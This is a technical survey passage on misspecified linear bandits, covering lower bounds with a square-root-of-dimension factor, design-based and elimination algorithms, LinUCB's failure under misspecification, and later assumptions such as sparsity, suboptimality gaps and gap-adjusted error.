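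The length L cancels out of the loss but affects the weights, whose length is the paying reward divided by L. In the example above, L is 1 and the weights have length 0.01. Linear bandit algorithms usually assume a limit on the length of the weights, but only a very strict limit would rule out this instance. Chan and colleagues also replace min(n, (k − 1)/2) with the safer min(n, k − 1)/4, which the argument supports at every horizon.

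### The logarithm and the number of actions

In Theorem F.1, the amplification factor falls as the number of actions rises:

| Features (d) | k = 10^6 | k = 10^9 | k = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 11,053 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| 100,000 | 30.1 | 24.6 | 21.3 |

This is odd, because extra actions should not help the learner. Zanette and colleagues' choice of 2K − 1 actions suggests the explanation. If there are far more actions than rounds, we can build the hard instance on about 2n of them and give the rest zero features and zero reward. The logarithm then depends on the number of rounds, not on k. With 11,053 features and 20,000 rounds, the factor is about 11.4, even with a trillion actions.

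The lower bound still contains a logarithmic factor. In the million-action example, √d is about 105, but the theorem proves a factor of only 10. Some algorithms have a loss of order ε√d for any features, so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(8 log k), about 10.5 here, times the constant in the upper bound. Theorem F.1 alone doesn't settle whether the worst loss is closer to 10ε or 100ε.

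The theorem also requires many actions relative to the number of rounds. Once the learner has tried every action, it knows the best one and stops losing reward. In the noise-free example, its average loss falls below the benchmark after 2.5 million rounds. Lattimore and colleagues say the case of interest is where the number of actions, k, is comparable to the number of rounds, n. A website choosing among 50 layouts with a million visitors doesn't need a linear model, and the lower bound isn't a concern there.

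### How bad the features have to be

In the hard instance, no two actions have similar features. Real features usually place similar actions close together, which can greatly shorten the search. Suppose the million actions came in 1,000 groups, with identical features within each group. The model must give all the actions in a group the same prediction, so their true rewards differ by at most 2ε. The learner can query one action per group and choose the best. It loses at most 2ε after 1,000 queries, which meets the benchmark. The number of queries needed therefore depends on the number of clearly different feature vectors, which can be far smaller than the number of actions.

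Lattimore and colleagues define a quantity λ that measures the difficulty of a particular set of features when the learner has q queries. For any choice of q actions, there is a largest absolute value that a linear function can reach anywhere in the action set while staying between −1 and 1 on the chosen actions. λ is the smallest such value over all choices of q actions. It plays a role similar to the Lebesgue constant, except that the learner chooses the sample.

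With q queries, the learner can estimate every reward to any accuracy worse than ε(1 + 2λ), but not to an accuracy better than ε(1 + λ). For features that indicate the cells of a partition, one query per cell makes λ equal to 1. In the million-action example, λ is at least 10 for every q below a million. This is because using the feature vector of any action outside the sample as the weights gives a function that is 1 on that action and at most 0.1 in absolute value on the sample. Multiplying this function by 10 makes it 10 on that action and keeps it at most 1 in absolute value on the sample. Estimating all the rewards to better than 11ε therefore takes all million queries. For the easier task of naming a single good action, Lattimore and colleagues have no lower bound in terms of λ.

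Chan and colleagues' own test problems are much smaller than the example. The last column of this table gives the amplification factor that results from putting their sizes into Theorem F.1:

| Test problem | Actions | Features | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences of eight letters | 65,536 | 32 | 0.6 |
| Superconducting materials | 21,263 | 81 | 1.0 |
| Random neural network, quadratic features | 16,384 | 210 | 1.6 |

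All three factors are below 2, so even with the worst features of these sizes, the theorem doesn't rule out a loss of 2ε. With a million actions, the factor exceeds 2 only when there are more than about 440 features.

The real features in these problems were also informative. On the superconductor data, where the task was to find the material with the highest critical temperature, every linear algorithm that Chan and colleagues tested beat a baseline that ignored the features. By contrast, in the instance where only one action gives a reward, no algorithm can do better than a search that ignores the features. On the superconductor data, the linear algorithms soon found materials with critical temperatures of about 120 but didn't reach the highest, 185. Chan and colleagues had added noise with a standard deviation of 100 to every measurement, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall came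 from the linear model.

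## 2019 to 2021: algorithms that match the lower bound

In the paper that proved the √d lower bound for bandits, Lattimore and colleagues also showed that, for any features, a learner can query a fairly small set of actions and then pick one that is worse than the best by at most about 2.8√d times ε. The learner doesn't need to know ε, but it must query the right actions. It can find them with the theory of experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans measurements in advance.

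### Choosing which actions to query

Suppose a learner can take many noisy measurements and has to divide them among the actions. A design ρ gives each action a a share ρ(a) of the measurements. The matrix

G(ρ) = Σ ρ(a) φ(a)φ(a)ᵀ,

summed over all actions, records how heavily the design samples each direction in feature space. For any action b, the number φ(b)ᵀG(ρ)⁻¹φ(b) is proportional to the variance of the least-squares prediction for b. It is large when b points in a direction that the design rarely samples. Let g(ρ) be the largest of these numbers over all actions.

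No design can bring g(ρ) below d, because the average of φ(a)ᵀG(ρ)⁻¹φ(a), weighted by ρ, is always d. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the best design reaches d for any set of features, and that it also maximizes the determinant of G(ρ).

*Sampling projections in the uniform norm* (Krieg, Pozharska and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. In the design ρ with the largest determinant, moving a tiny share of the measurements to an action b changes the logarithm of the determinant at the rate φ(b)ᵀG(ρ)⁻¹φ(b) − d. This rate can't be positive because the determinant is already at its maximum, so φ(b)ᵀG(ρ)⁻¹φ(b) is at most d for every action b.

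The choice of design strongly affects g(ρ). In the earlier example with 999 actions of feature 0.1 and an outlier of feature 1, spreading the measurements evenly across all actions gives g(ρ) ≈ 91, while putting them all on the outlier gives g(ρ) = 1, the best possible value for a single feature.

An exactly optimal design may need as many as d(d + 1)/2 different actions. Lattimore and colleagues therefore accept g(ρ) ≤ 2d, which requires at most 4d·log log d + 16 actions. For 11,053 features, that is about 98,700 actions. Computing the design takes roughly kd² steps, and the algorithm needs the features of every action, but not its reward.

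### Where the square root comes from

The learner queries each action in the design once, without noise, and computes the weighted least-squares estimate

θ̂ = G(ρ)⁻¹ Σ ρ(a) μ(a) φ(a).

If the rewards were exactly linear, θ̂ would equal θ, so only the leftovers Δ(a) cause an error. For any action b, the prediction shifts by

⟨φ(b), θ̂ − θ⟩ = Σ ρ(a) Δ(a) w(a), where w(a) = φ(b)ᵀG(ρ)⁻¹φ(a).

The number w(a) is the influence of the measurement at a on the prediction for b. The bound then takes three steps:

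1. Each leftover is at most ε in absolute value, so the shift is at most ε Σ ρ(a)|w(a)|. This is Hölder's inequality.
2. An average of absolute values is never larger than the root mean square, so the shift is at most ε√(Σ ρ(a)w(a)²). This is Jensen's inequality.
3. Expanding the square gives Σ ρ(a)w(a)² = φ(b)ᵀG(ρ)⁻¹φ(b), which is at most 2d by the choice of design.

The shift is therefore at most ε√(2d). Adding the leftover at b itself, the estimated reward of every action is within ε(1 + √(2d)) of its true reward. The action with the highest estimate therefore loses at most twice that amount,

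2ε(1 + √(2d)).

Hölder's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every leftover has the same sign as its influence on b. If the signs were random and independent instead, most of the leftovers would cancel. For a design spread evenly over 98,700 actions with 11,053 features, the typical shift would then be at most about half of ε, compared with the worst-case bound of 149ε.

Jensen's inequality is tight when all the measurements influence b equally, but it can be very loose when only a few do. Suppose the features indicate the d cells of a partition and the design queries one action per cell. Only the query in b's cell influences b. It has a share of 1/d and an influence of d, so the average influence is 1, but the root mean square is √d. The true amplification is 1, and the factor √d comes entirely from Jensen's inequality.

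The maximum over all b of the sum in the first step is the Lebesgue constant of least squares for this design. *Beyond Least Squares* therefore treats the 2019 bound as a special case that replaces the Lebesgue constant with its upper bound, √g(ρ).

### What separates the two bounds

For the million-action example of the previous section, with d = 11,053 and ε = 0.001, the guarantee is a loss of at most 0.30 after about 98,700 queries. The lower bound is a loss of 0.01 for a learner that searches fewer than about half of the actions. In the instance behind that lower bound, every action satisfies the guarantee, because none is more than 0.01 worse than the best.

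The two losses differ by a factor of about 30, the product of three smaller factors. A factor of 2 arises because the learner may overestimate the action it picks and underestimate the best one. A factor of √2 comes from using a design with g(ρ) ≤ 2d, and an exactly optimal design would reduce the loss to 0.21. The remaining factor of about 10.5 is the logarithmic factor √(8 ln k) in the lower bound.

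Van Roy and Dong compared upper and lower bounds of this kind in the same month. Their upper bound uses a different algorithm, in which the learner keeps every weight vector of length at most 1 whose root-mean-square error on the rewards so far is at most ε, and queries the action on which these vectors disagree most. Every query made while the disagreement is large multiplies a determinant by at least 3/2. The determinant can grow only so far because the feature vectors have bounded length, so the disagreement becomes small after at most 3d·ln(1 + 1/(dε²)) queries. This argument comes from work on the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which no reward can be reliably predicted from the earlier ones. In the million-action example, their bound gives a loss of 0.78 after 150,000 queries, so the design-based bound is better there.

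Van Roy and Dong then fix the tolerated loss at 1/4 and ask which values of ε and d make learning hard. With a single rewarding action of reward 1, the lower bound applies when

ε√d ≥ √(8 ln k),

which is about 10.5 for a million actions. Their efficient algorithm works when ε√d ≤ 1/100. Between these values, neither result applies.

They chose 1/100 for simplicity, and the range is narrower than it looks. Lattimore and colleagues' guarantee stays below 1/4 until ε√d reaches about 0.088. For the lower bound, the rewarding action only needs a reward slightly above 1/4 to cause an unacceptable loss, which lowers the threshold from 10.5 to about 2.6. These limits again differ by a factor of 30. For 11,053 features, about 98,700 queries are enough when ε is below 0.00083, and some instances require searching half of the actions when ε is above 0.025. More actions widen the gap because the lower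 bound requires a larger ε√d.

Van Roy and Dong interpret the lower-bound condition as the rate at which adding uninformative features reduces the approximation error. With d features, an error of √(8 ln k/d) is achievable without any knowledge of the reward. If a model achieves a much smaller error with the same number of features, its features must contain information about the reward.

This is why a small ε√d makes learning possible, but a large one doesn't prove that the features are useless. For example, a partition into 10,000 cells with ε = 0.11 has ε√d = 11, which is above the threshold for a million actions, but one query per cell is still enough to find an action within 2ε of the best.

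### The right factor for a given set of features

The previous section introduced λ, the largest absolute value a linear function can reach on any action while staying between −1 and 1 on q optimally chosen actions. Lattimore and colleagues give short proofs of their two bounds on estimation in terms of λ.

For the upper bound, the learner queries the best q actions and picks any weights that fit the observed rewards to within ε. The ideal weights also fit them to within ε, so the two linear functions differ by at most 2ε on the queried actions and by at most 2ελ on any other action. The ideal linear function can itself differ from the true reward by up to ε, so the total error is at most ε(1 + 2λ).

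For the lower bound, suppose every observed reward is 0. A linear function that stays within ε of 0 on the queried actions may still reach ελ on some other action, and the reward there can exceed the linear function by another ε. The same holds with all signs reversed, so that action's reward could be ε(1 + λ) or −ε(1 + λ). Any estimate is therefore off by at least ε(1 + λ) in one of the two cases.

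When the learner only has to name a good action, q queries limit the loss to just over 2ε(1 + 2λ), but a matching lower bound is missing.

The case where every observed reward is 0 gives a rough lower bound, at least when λ is greater than 1. The learner names the same action whether the unseen rewards are as described or have all their signs reversed. Its losses in these two cases add up to the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, which is at least ε(1 + λ), so it loses at least ε(1 + λ)/2 in one of them. The best guarantee for q queries is then known only to within a factor of 8.

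Mathematicians who study approximation have worked on the same quantity, because they also want to control a function everywhere from a few of its values. For a long time, many of their results assumed an inequality between the maximum of a function and its root mean square. According to *A survey on sampling recovery* (2026), David Krieg then pointed out that the 1960 theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz supplies such an inequality for every finite-dimensional space of functions. The results for arbitrary features now look like this:

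| Number of queries | Amplification factor that any features allow |
|---|---|
| d | order d |
| 2d | order √d |
| exponential in d | constant |

Krieg and colleagues explain that none of these entries can be improved in general. With exactly d queries, the factor must be at least proportional to d for some features. With any fixed multiple of d queries, no linear estimate that is exact when the reward is linear can guarantee a factor of lower order than √d. For some features, achieving a constant factor takes exponentially many queries.

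Krieg and colleagues' result for 2d queries removes the log log d factor from the 2019 bound, but its factor of 60√d has a much larger constant. In the million-action example, their method needs only 22,106 queries, but it guarantees a loss of at most 12.6 instead of 0.30.

Features other than random directions can be hard. *Sampling discretization of the uniform norm* (2021) gives a lower bound of order √(d/log d) for trigonometric functions whose frequencies grow exponentially, and shows that randomly chosen frequencies are also hard with high probability. The Lebesgue constant of a Fourier series, which uses consecutive frequencies, is only of order log d.

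### Limiting the loss while learning

To limit cumulative regret when rewards are noisy, Lattimore and colleagues use phased elimination, an algorithm that works in episodes:

1. It computes a near-optimal design for the actions still under consideration.
2. It plays those actions in proportion to their shares, about m times in total.
3. It fits the weights by least squares and drops every action whose predicted reward is more than 4√(d·log(1/α)/m) below the highest prediction, where α is a small failure probability.
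4. It doubles m and starts again.

In each episode, the prediction for an action is off by at most 2ε√d because of misspecification and √(4d·log(1/α)/m) because of noise. Doubling m shrinks the second term but not the first. If the true rewards differ by at most 1, the total regret over n rounds is at most a constant times

√(dn·log(nk)) + ε√d·n·log n.

The first term is the usual estimation error. The second comes from misspecification, and its √d factor matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when the number of actions is comparable to the number of rounds.

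The factor log n appears because the elimination rule does not account for ε. The rule may drop the best remaining action and keep one that is worse by up to 2ε(1 + 2√d). This can happen again in the next episode, and the number of episodes grows with log n. If the learner knows ε, it can add 4ε√d to the threshold for dropping an action. With high probability it then never drops the best action, which removes the log n factor.

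If we ignore that factor and the constants, the misspecification term overtakes the estimation term after about log(nk)/ε² rounds, whatever the dimension. With a million actions and ε = 0.001, this takes about 31 million rounds. At one million rounds and 11,053 features, the bound is useless because, even with a constant of 1, the misspecification term is about 1.45 million, which is more than the learner could lose.

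### A standard algorithm that fails

Contextual bandits are problems in which the available actions change from round to round, as on a news site where the reader and the available articles change with every visit. Phased elimination is hard to adapt to them because it relies on every action in its design being available to play.

The usual choice is LinUCB, which uses the same optimistic principle as OFUL. It adds an uncertainty bonus to the predicted reward of each available action, then plays the action with the highest total. Lattimore and colleagues show that a tiny misspecification error can mislead it completely, even with two features and no noise.

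In their example, the ideal weights are (1/2, −1/2). During the first half of the rounds, the only available action is (ε, 0) in odd rounds and (0, ε) in even rounds. The ideal weights predict rewards of ε/2 and −ε/2, but the actual rewards differ from these by −ε and ε, which makes them −ε/2 and ε/2. Least squares therefore fits weights close to (−1/2, 1/2), with both signs wrong.

During the second half, the learner chooses between (2, 1), which has a reward of 1/2, and (0, 0), which has a reward of 0. The fitted weights predict about −1/2 for (2, 1). With ε = 0.1 and a million rounds, LinUCB's bonus for this action is about 0.37, which isn't enough to make it look better than (0, 0). So LinUCB plays (0, 0), which reveals nothing about the weights, and it repeats this choice until the end. It loses 1/2 in each of the last 500,000 rounds, or 250,000 in total. (The printed proof gives a regret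 of n/2, but these rewards give n/4. The conclusion is the same.)

The loss of 1/2 is 5ε in this case. With ε = 0.01 and 100 million rounds, LinUCB makes the same mistake and loses 50ε per round. The amplification factor therefore has no upper limit, even with only two features. LinUCB's bonus shrinks as data accumulate because it is designed for noise, which averages out. The algorithm then relies on weights that the misspecification error has pushed in the wrong direction.

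The correction is to add another bonus,

ε Σ |aᵀG⁻¹X(s)|,

where the sum runs over all past rounds s, X(s) is the feature vector played in round s, and G is the identity matrix plus the sum of X(s)X(s)ᵀ. This is the most that the past leftovers can have changed the prediction for a. In the example, it adds almost 3 to the value of (2, 1), so the learner tries that action and finds out that it is good. The corrected algorithm's regret is of order

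d√n·log n + εn√(d·log n).

The algorithm needs the value of ε to compute the bonus, and so does the contextual bandit algorithm that Zanette and colleagues proposed a few months later.

### Learning without knowing the error

In practice, the learner doesn't know ε. If it assumes too small a value, its bonus may not protect it against the misspecification, and if it assumes too large a value, it explores more than necessary. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether an algorithm for contextual linear bandits could achieve similar regret without knowing ε. Foster, Gentile and colleagues gave one in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2020).

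They start from SquareCB, an algorithm from *Beyond UCB* (2020) for problems with K actions per round. SquareCB can use any regression method that predicts rewards in sequence with a small total squared error. It plays each action other than the one with the highest predicted reward with probability 1/(K + γ·gap), where gap is the difference between the highest prediction and that action's prediction. The action with the highest prediction gets the remaining probability. A larger γ means less exploration.

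Apart from estimation error, the loss per round is at most of order K/γ + γε². The first term comes from exploring K actions, and the second comes from relying on a model with error ε. The two terms are equal at γ = √K/ε, where their sum is 2ε√K. For linear models with very many actions, Foster and colleagues replace SquareCB's probabilities with a distribution closely related to an optimal design. The bound then depends on d instead of K, which gives the familiar ε√d.

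The best γ still depends on ε, which the learner can't easily estimate from data because it never sees the true mean rewards. Foster and colleagues instead run several copies of the algorithm, tuned for errors of e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³ and so on. For a million rounds, 13 copies are enough to ensure that one is tuned for an error within a factor of e of ε, unless ε is negligible. A master bandit algorithm selects which copy chooses the action in each round.

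The difficulty is that a copy learns only from the rounds in which it acts. The best copy may start badly, get few rounds and therefore stay bad. Foster and colleagues show that having few rounds increases only the part of a copy's regret that comes from estimation error. The size of that part doesn't depend on ε, so they can design a master algorithm that compensates for it without knowing ε. The expected regret over T rounds is of order

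d√T·log T + ε√d·T.

Here ε can also be based on an average over rounds, which is a weaker assumption than a uniform bound. The average is of the squares of the largest misspecification error among the actions available in each round. A model that is badly wrong in a few rare situations can therefore still have a small ε.

### When only a few actions are available at a time

SquareCB's bound of ε√K·T holds for any class of models, linear or not, because the complexity of the class affects only the estimation error. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) proves a lower bound with the same √K factor for most algorithms that rely on regression, so the dependence on the number of actions K is optimal for this kind of algorithm.

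For linear models, Foster and colleagues also prove a bound in which the average dimension of the available action sets replaces d in the misspecification term. If a site shows each reader one of 20 candidate articles, this dimension is at most 20, even when the articles have 11,053 features. The factor is then at most √20, about 4.5, instead of √11,053, about 105. The worst case for √d requires a huge number of actions to be available at once, but many recommendation systems choose from a short list.

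### Later improvements

Foster and colleagues' bound is on the expected regret, so it doesn't rule out an occasional run with much larger regret. *Contexts can be Cheap* (Hanna, Yang and Fragouli, 2022) gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − 1/T when the action sets are independent random draws from a fixed distribution.

They turn the contextual problem into one with fixed actions. Each possible weight vector θ becomes a single action, the policy of always playing whatever looks best under θ. Its features are the average features of the actions the policy plays. If the original rewards are linear, its expected reward is linear in those features, so phased elimination applies. When the learner doesn't know the distribution of action sets, it has to estimate the average features from past rounds. This adds a misspecification error of order 1/√T, up to logarithms, which phased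 elimination can tolerate.

The resulting regret is of order d√(T·log T) + ε√d·T·log T. The estimation term is smaller than the one in Foster and colleagues' bound by a factor of √(log T), but the misspecification term is larger by a factor of log T, so which bound is better depends on ε. Hanna and colleagues can remove the extra log T if the learner knows ε.

*Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) shows that an algorithm can also adapt to unknown ε in adversarial linear contextual bandits, again with extra logarithmic factors. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends the high-probability bound to action sets that follow a Markov chain. The misspecification term is still of order ε√d·T·log T when ε is unknown, and knowing ε still removes only the log T factor.

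## 2023 to 2026: extra assumptions that remove the dimension factor in bandits

By 2021, algorithms had come within logarithmic factors of the worst-case lower bound, so a learner that knows only d and ε can't do much better than a loss of order ε√d. Later work adds assumptions about the reward. Some of these remove the factor √d, but the learner then usually needs a very long search or a model that is already accurate to about 1/√d.

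### Only a few features matter

Suppose only s of the d weights are nonzero. For example, a shop might record a thousand facts about each product, of which three affect sales. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* studies whether this sparsity removes the factor √d. Its main results are for noiseless rewards, and for features and weights of length at most 1.

The first algorithm in the paper works by elimination. It combines every choice of s coordinates with a fine grid of possible weights on them, and treats each combination as a guess. At least one guess is nearly right. Whenever two guesses clearly disagree about some action, the learner queries that action, and the answer rules out at least one of them. Once the remaining guesses agree everywhere to within a few ε, the learner can use any of them. Its predictions are then within 4ε of the true rewards, so it loses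 at most 8ε. (The printed algorithm compares only guesses that use different coordinates, so wrong weights on the right coordinates can survive. Comparing every pair fixes this without raising the order of the query bound.)

The loss is proportional to ε regardless of the dimension d. The number of queries is at most of order (1/ε)^s · C(d, s), where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s coordinates out of d. For a fixed s, this bound is polynomial in d and 1/ε.

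A second algorithm does without the grid. For each choice of s coordinates, it fits the weights by least squares on an optimal design, which amplifies the error by √s instead of √d. It then eliminates choices of coordinates in the same way, and loses at most 6ε(1 + √(2s)). With 1,000 features and ε = 0.01, the bounds are:

| Nonzero weights (s) | Queries for a loss of 8ε | Queries, second algorithm | Loss, second algorithm |
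|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 80 billion | about 7.5 million | 18ε |
| 3 | about 10^16 | about 3 billion | 21ε |
| 4 | about 10^21 | about 950 billion | 23ε |

The 2019 algorithm that ignores sparsity guarantees a loss of 91ε after about 7,750 queries. Using sparsity gives a much smaller loss, but is useful only for enormous action sets, because a learner can always try every action instead. With three relevant features, even the sparsity-based algorithm that needs fewer queries is useful only when there are more than three billion actions.

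The paper proves that finding an action within δ of the best can require a number of queries exponential in s·ε/δ, unless δ is so large that ε/δ falls below a constant times s/d. If δ is a fixed multiple of ε, the number of queries is exponential in s. If δ is ε√s, the exponent is still of order √s, and it falls to a constant only when δ is of order sε.

The paper calls its bounds nearly tight, but they are so only in the sense that both are exponential in s. In the proof, the lower bound's exponent is roughly s/16 for a loss of 2ε. With 100 relevant features, the lower bound is only about 500 queries, while the upper bound is many orders of magnitude larger.

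A third algorithm compresses the features at random into fewer dimensions. Fewer dimensions mean less amplification, but the compression adds its own error. The best compromise gives a loss of order (log k)^(1/4)·√ε for k actions, after about √(log k)/ε queries. This bound doesn't depend on s, so it doesn't really come from sparsity. The loss grows with √ε, so halving ε reduces it by only 29%. Ignoring constants, the loss is below sε when log k is below s⁴ε². For a million actions and ε = 0.01, this requires s to be at least 20.

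### A clear winner

Another assumption is that the best action is better than every other by at least some fixed gap. If every prediction is off by less than half the gap, the action with the highest prediction is the best one, so the learner loses nothing by choosing it. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) uses the gap assumption to show that a learner can stop losing reward when ε is below about gap/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

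They modify OFUL, which fits its weights to all past rounds. After n rounds, misspecification can widen OFUL's confidence radius by ε√n, which grows without limit. The modified algorithm fits only the rounds in which the chosen action's uncertainty was at least a threshold Γ. An action's uncertainty is how poorly the earlier data cover its direction in feature space. At most about d/Γ² rounds can meet this threshold, because each one reduces the uncertainty in its direction.

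The factor √d comes back because misspecification adds ε√d/Γ to the confidence radius when the fit uses d/Γ² rounds. The prediction error for an action is the radius times the action's uncertainty, which is below Γ in every round the algorithm leaves out. The two factors of Γ cancel, so the error from misspecification is ε√d for any threshold Γ. Selecting data keeps this error from growing with n but can't push it below ε√d. An error of that size is harmless if it is smaller than the gap.

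Setting Γ to order gap/√d also controls the noise, so the left-out rounds add no regret. The total regret is then of order d²/gap with high probability, however long the learner plays. The expected regret still grows with the logarithm of n, because the rare failures can add a lot of regret. Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound of the same order for SupLinUCB, an older algorithm that eliminates actions in stages and does not require the gap or ε as inputs.

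For larger errors, the lower bound again uses the instance with one rewarding action. The gap there equals that action's reward, which is the amplified loss of order ε√d, so assuming a gap doesn't exclude the instance. If ε is at least 3·gap·√(8 log k/(d − 1)), any algorithm with sublinear regret on all such instances loses about the full gap in each round until the number of rounds is comparable to the number of actions. After that, an ordinary bandit algorithm that ignores the features does equally well. Du, Lee and colleagues had found a threshold of the same form for deterministic environments in 2020.

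With a gap, the loss per round falls to zero when ε is below the threshold, and the worst-case loss is the whole gap when ε is above it, so the loss isn't proportional to ε. With 10,000 features and a gap of 0.5, the threshold is about ε = 0.005, up to logarithmic factors.

The theorem as printed requires a much smaller error than gap/√d. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation with 16 features, 100 actions and a gap of about 0.18, which makes gap/√d 0.045. They set ε to 0.02, and the algorithm worked even though the theorem would require an error below 0.0001. Over 10,000 rounds, standard OFUL had a regret of 405, including 5 in the last 1,000 rounds. Data selection with Γ = 0.05 reduced the total to 236, with no regret in the last 1,000 rounds. With Γ = 0.13 it left out too much data, and the average rose to 1,790. SupLinUCB also had no regret at the end, but its total was 748. The corrected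 LinUCB of Lattimore and colleagues had a regret of 433 and took more than seven hours, compared with 15 seconds for OFUL, because it has to recompute its extra bonus over all past rounds.

Their second experiment gives some idea of how demanding the condition is for real features. In each round, the learner sees one picture of a cat and one of a dog, each described by 512 features from a neural network, and earns 1 for picking the cat. The gap is 1 by construction, so gap/√d is about 0.044. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model to all 25,000 pictures and kept only those it predicted well enough:

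| Largest error allowed | Pictures kept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20,827 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 6,430 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 4,850 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 3,791 | 15% |

Meeting the condition even roughly meant discarding four fifths of the data. The fit used least squares, which doesn't minimize the largest error, so better weights may exist. SupLinUCB's regret levelled off when errors were at most 0.1. With errors up to 0.5, no setting of the data-selection algorithm did comparably well.

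### Errors that shrink near the best action

A model used for optimization has to be accurate about good actions, but it matters less whether it predicts a terrible action as bad or very bad. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, turn this into a condition they call gap-adjusted misspecification. For some weights and some fraction ρ below 1 (unrelated to the designs of the previous section), the leftover at every action must satisfy

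|Δ(a)| ≤ ρ · (μ* − μ(a)).

The allowed error for each action is a fixed share ρ of the gap between its reward and the best action's reward, so the model must be exact at the best action. For any worse action, the prediction is at most μ(a) + ρ(μ* − μ(a)), which is below μ*. A learner with the right weights would therefore always choose a best action, and the benchmark loss is 0 instead of 2ε. A weaker version of the condition also allows all predictions to be too high or too low by the same constant, which the learner can estimate by adding one constant feature.

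Liu, Yin and Wang prove that unmodified LinUCB then has regret of order √n in the number of rounds, up to logarithms. Misspecification widens the confidence set, which can raise the regret, and higher regret allows larger errors at the actions played. Each pass through this loop multiplies the effect by a number of order ρ²d²·log n. If ρ is below a small constant times 1/(d√(log n)), that number is less than 1 and the effect shrinks with each pass, so the regret due to misspecification is bounded by a fraction of the total regret.

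They point out that 1/√(log n) is still about 0.19 after a trillion rounds, and conclude that LinUCB tolerates a roughly constant level of misspecification. This conclusion leaves out the factor 1/(8d) in their condition. With ten features (d = 10), a trillion rounds and all the other constants equal to 1, the condition requires ρ to be below about 0.0025.

They also conjectured that some other algorithm would work for any ρ below 1. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) disproved this in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* by reusing the instance with one rewarding action. The ideal weights for that instance are exact at the best action and off by at most ε at the others. Those other actions all have a gap of δ, so the instance satisfies the gap-adjusted condition with ρ = ε/δ. In the example with a million actions and 11,053 features, ρ is 0.1, and the learner still has to search half the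 actions. In general, if ρ is at least √(8 log(3n)/(d − 1)), some instance forces regret proportional to n.

The same paper shows that ρ of order 1/√d is small enough for regret of order √n. Its algorithm is a form of phased elimination. In each phase, misspecification can shift predictions by about 2√d times the largest error among the remaining actions. But if those actions are all within some distance of the best, their errors are at most ρ times that distance. With ρ = 1/(64√d), the shift is at most 1/32 of the distance. The learner can then safely drop the worse actions and halve the distance in the next phase, which also halves the bound on the error that √d amplifies.

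*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, the 2025 extension of the original paper, independently reaches a similar result, with ρ up to 1/(16√d). If there is also a fixed gap between the best action and the rest, the regret is of order d·log(kn)/gap. The algorithm changes its plan only about log n times, which helps when each change means deploying a new system.

This condition permits only small errors. Rewards in these theorems differ by at most 1, so with ρ = 1/(16√d) no error can exceed ρ, which is 0.0006 for 11,053 features. By the 2019 bound, a uniform error of that size would by itself guarantee a loss of at most about 0.18 in any large dimension. With the condition, the loss falls to zero.

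Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues also give a more general method, which treats misspecification as if someone were tampering with the rewards. Let C be the total error at the actions the learner actually plays. Some algorithms guarantee a regret R of at most A√n + B·C. Under the gap-adjusted condition, C is at most about ρR, so

R ≤ A√n / (1 − Bρ), provided that Bρ is less than 1.

For linear bandits, the best possible B is of order d, since an adversary can change the tampering each round. The method therefore requires ρ below about 1/d, a stricter condition than phased elimination requires. But it also works in reinforcement learning with H steps and nearly linear transitions, where it requires ρ below about 1/(dH).

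### Large errors that leave the ranking intact

All the assumptions so far either require small errors or give a loss that grows with the errors. Yet a model can be badly wrong about every reward and still rank the best action first. Banerjee and Gopalan (2023), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, characterize instances in which the model ranks the best action first regardless of how the learner samples actions.

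Their example has two actions with a single feature, which is 3 for the first action and 1 for the second. The true rewards are 20 and 18. The weight that minimizes the largest error is 9.5, which predicts rewards of 28.5 and 9.5, so ε is 8.5, more than four times the gap between the true rewards. But fitting only the first action gives a weight of about 6.7, fitting only the second gives 18, and least squares on any mixture of the two gives a weight in between. All of these weights are positive, so the model always ranks the first action higher, and a learner that follows it loses no reward.

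With d features, any d actions whose features are linearly independent have weights that fit their d rewards exactly. Any least-squares fit to noise-free rewards is a weighted average of these exact fits, whatever the sampling proportions. So if every exact fit ranks the best action first, every least-squares fit does too. The converse also holds. Banerjee and Gopalan define the robust observation region as the set of reward vectors for which every exact fit ranks the best action first.

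The test correctly rejects the earlier examples. In the example with 999 ordinary actions and one outlier, the exact fits were 0.5 and −0.6, and a positive weight ranks the outlier first. In the example with one rewarding action, fitting any d independent actions with zero reward gives zero weights, which don't distinguish the best action from the others.

The size of the error can be almost irrelevant for nonlinear models. If a model class can predict only nearly equal rewards for two actions whose true rewards are 20 and 3, every prediction is far off. But the closest model in the class still predicts a very slightly higher reward for the first action, which is enough to identify it as the better one.

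For linear models, Banerjee and Gopalan prove regret of order √n for unmodified LinUCB and ε-greedy when the rewards are inside the region by some margin. The misspecification error doesn't appear in the bound. In round t, ε-greedy plays a random action with probability ε = 1/√t and otherwise the action with the highest predicted reward. This ε is unrelated to misspecification. Over n rounds, ε-greedy makes about 2√n random plays, which accounts for the order of its bound.

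The bound holds only after a very long time. The proof requires the average observed reward of every action to be close to its true mean, and ε-greedy collects those observations through its random plays. With 1,000 actions and a margin of 0.1, the proof's bound on the chance of a wrong greedy choice stays above 1 for more than 300 billion rounds. A learner that ignored the features would find a good action much sooner. The result explains why a wrong model doesn't always do harm, but the proof doesn't show that the model helps.

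Banerjee and Gopalan suggest that this robustness may explain why approximate value-based methods often succeed in complex environments. That is plausible, but confirming it would require showing that the rewards in those environments pass the test, which requires knowing the rewards.

### Finding every good action

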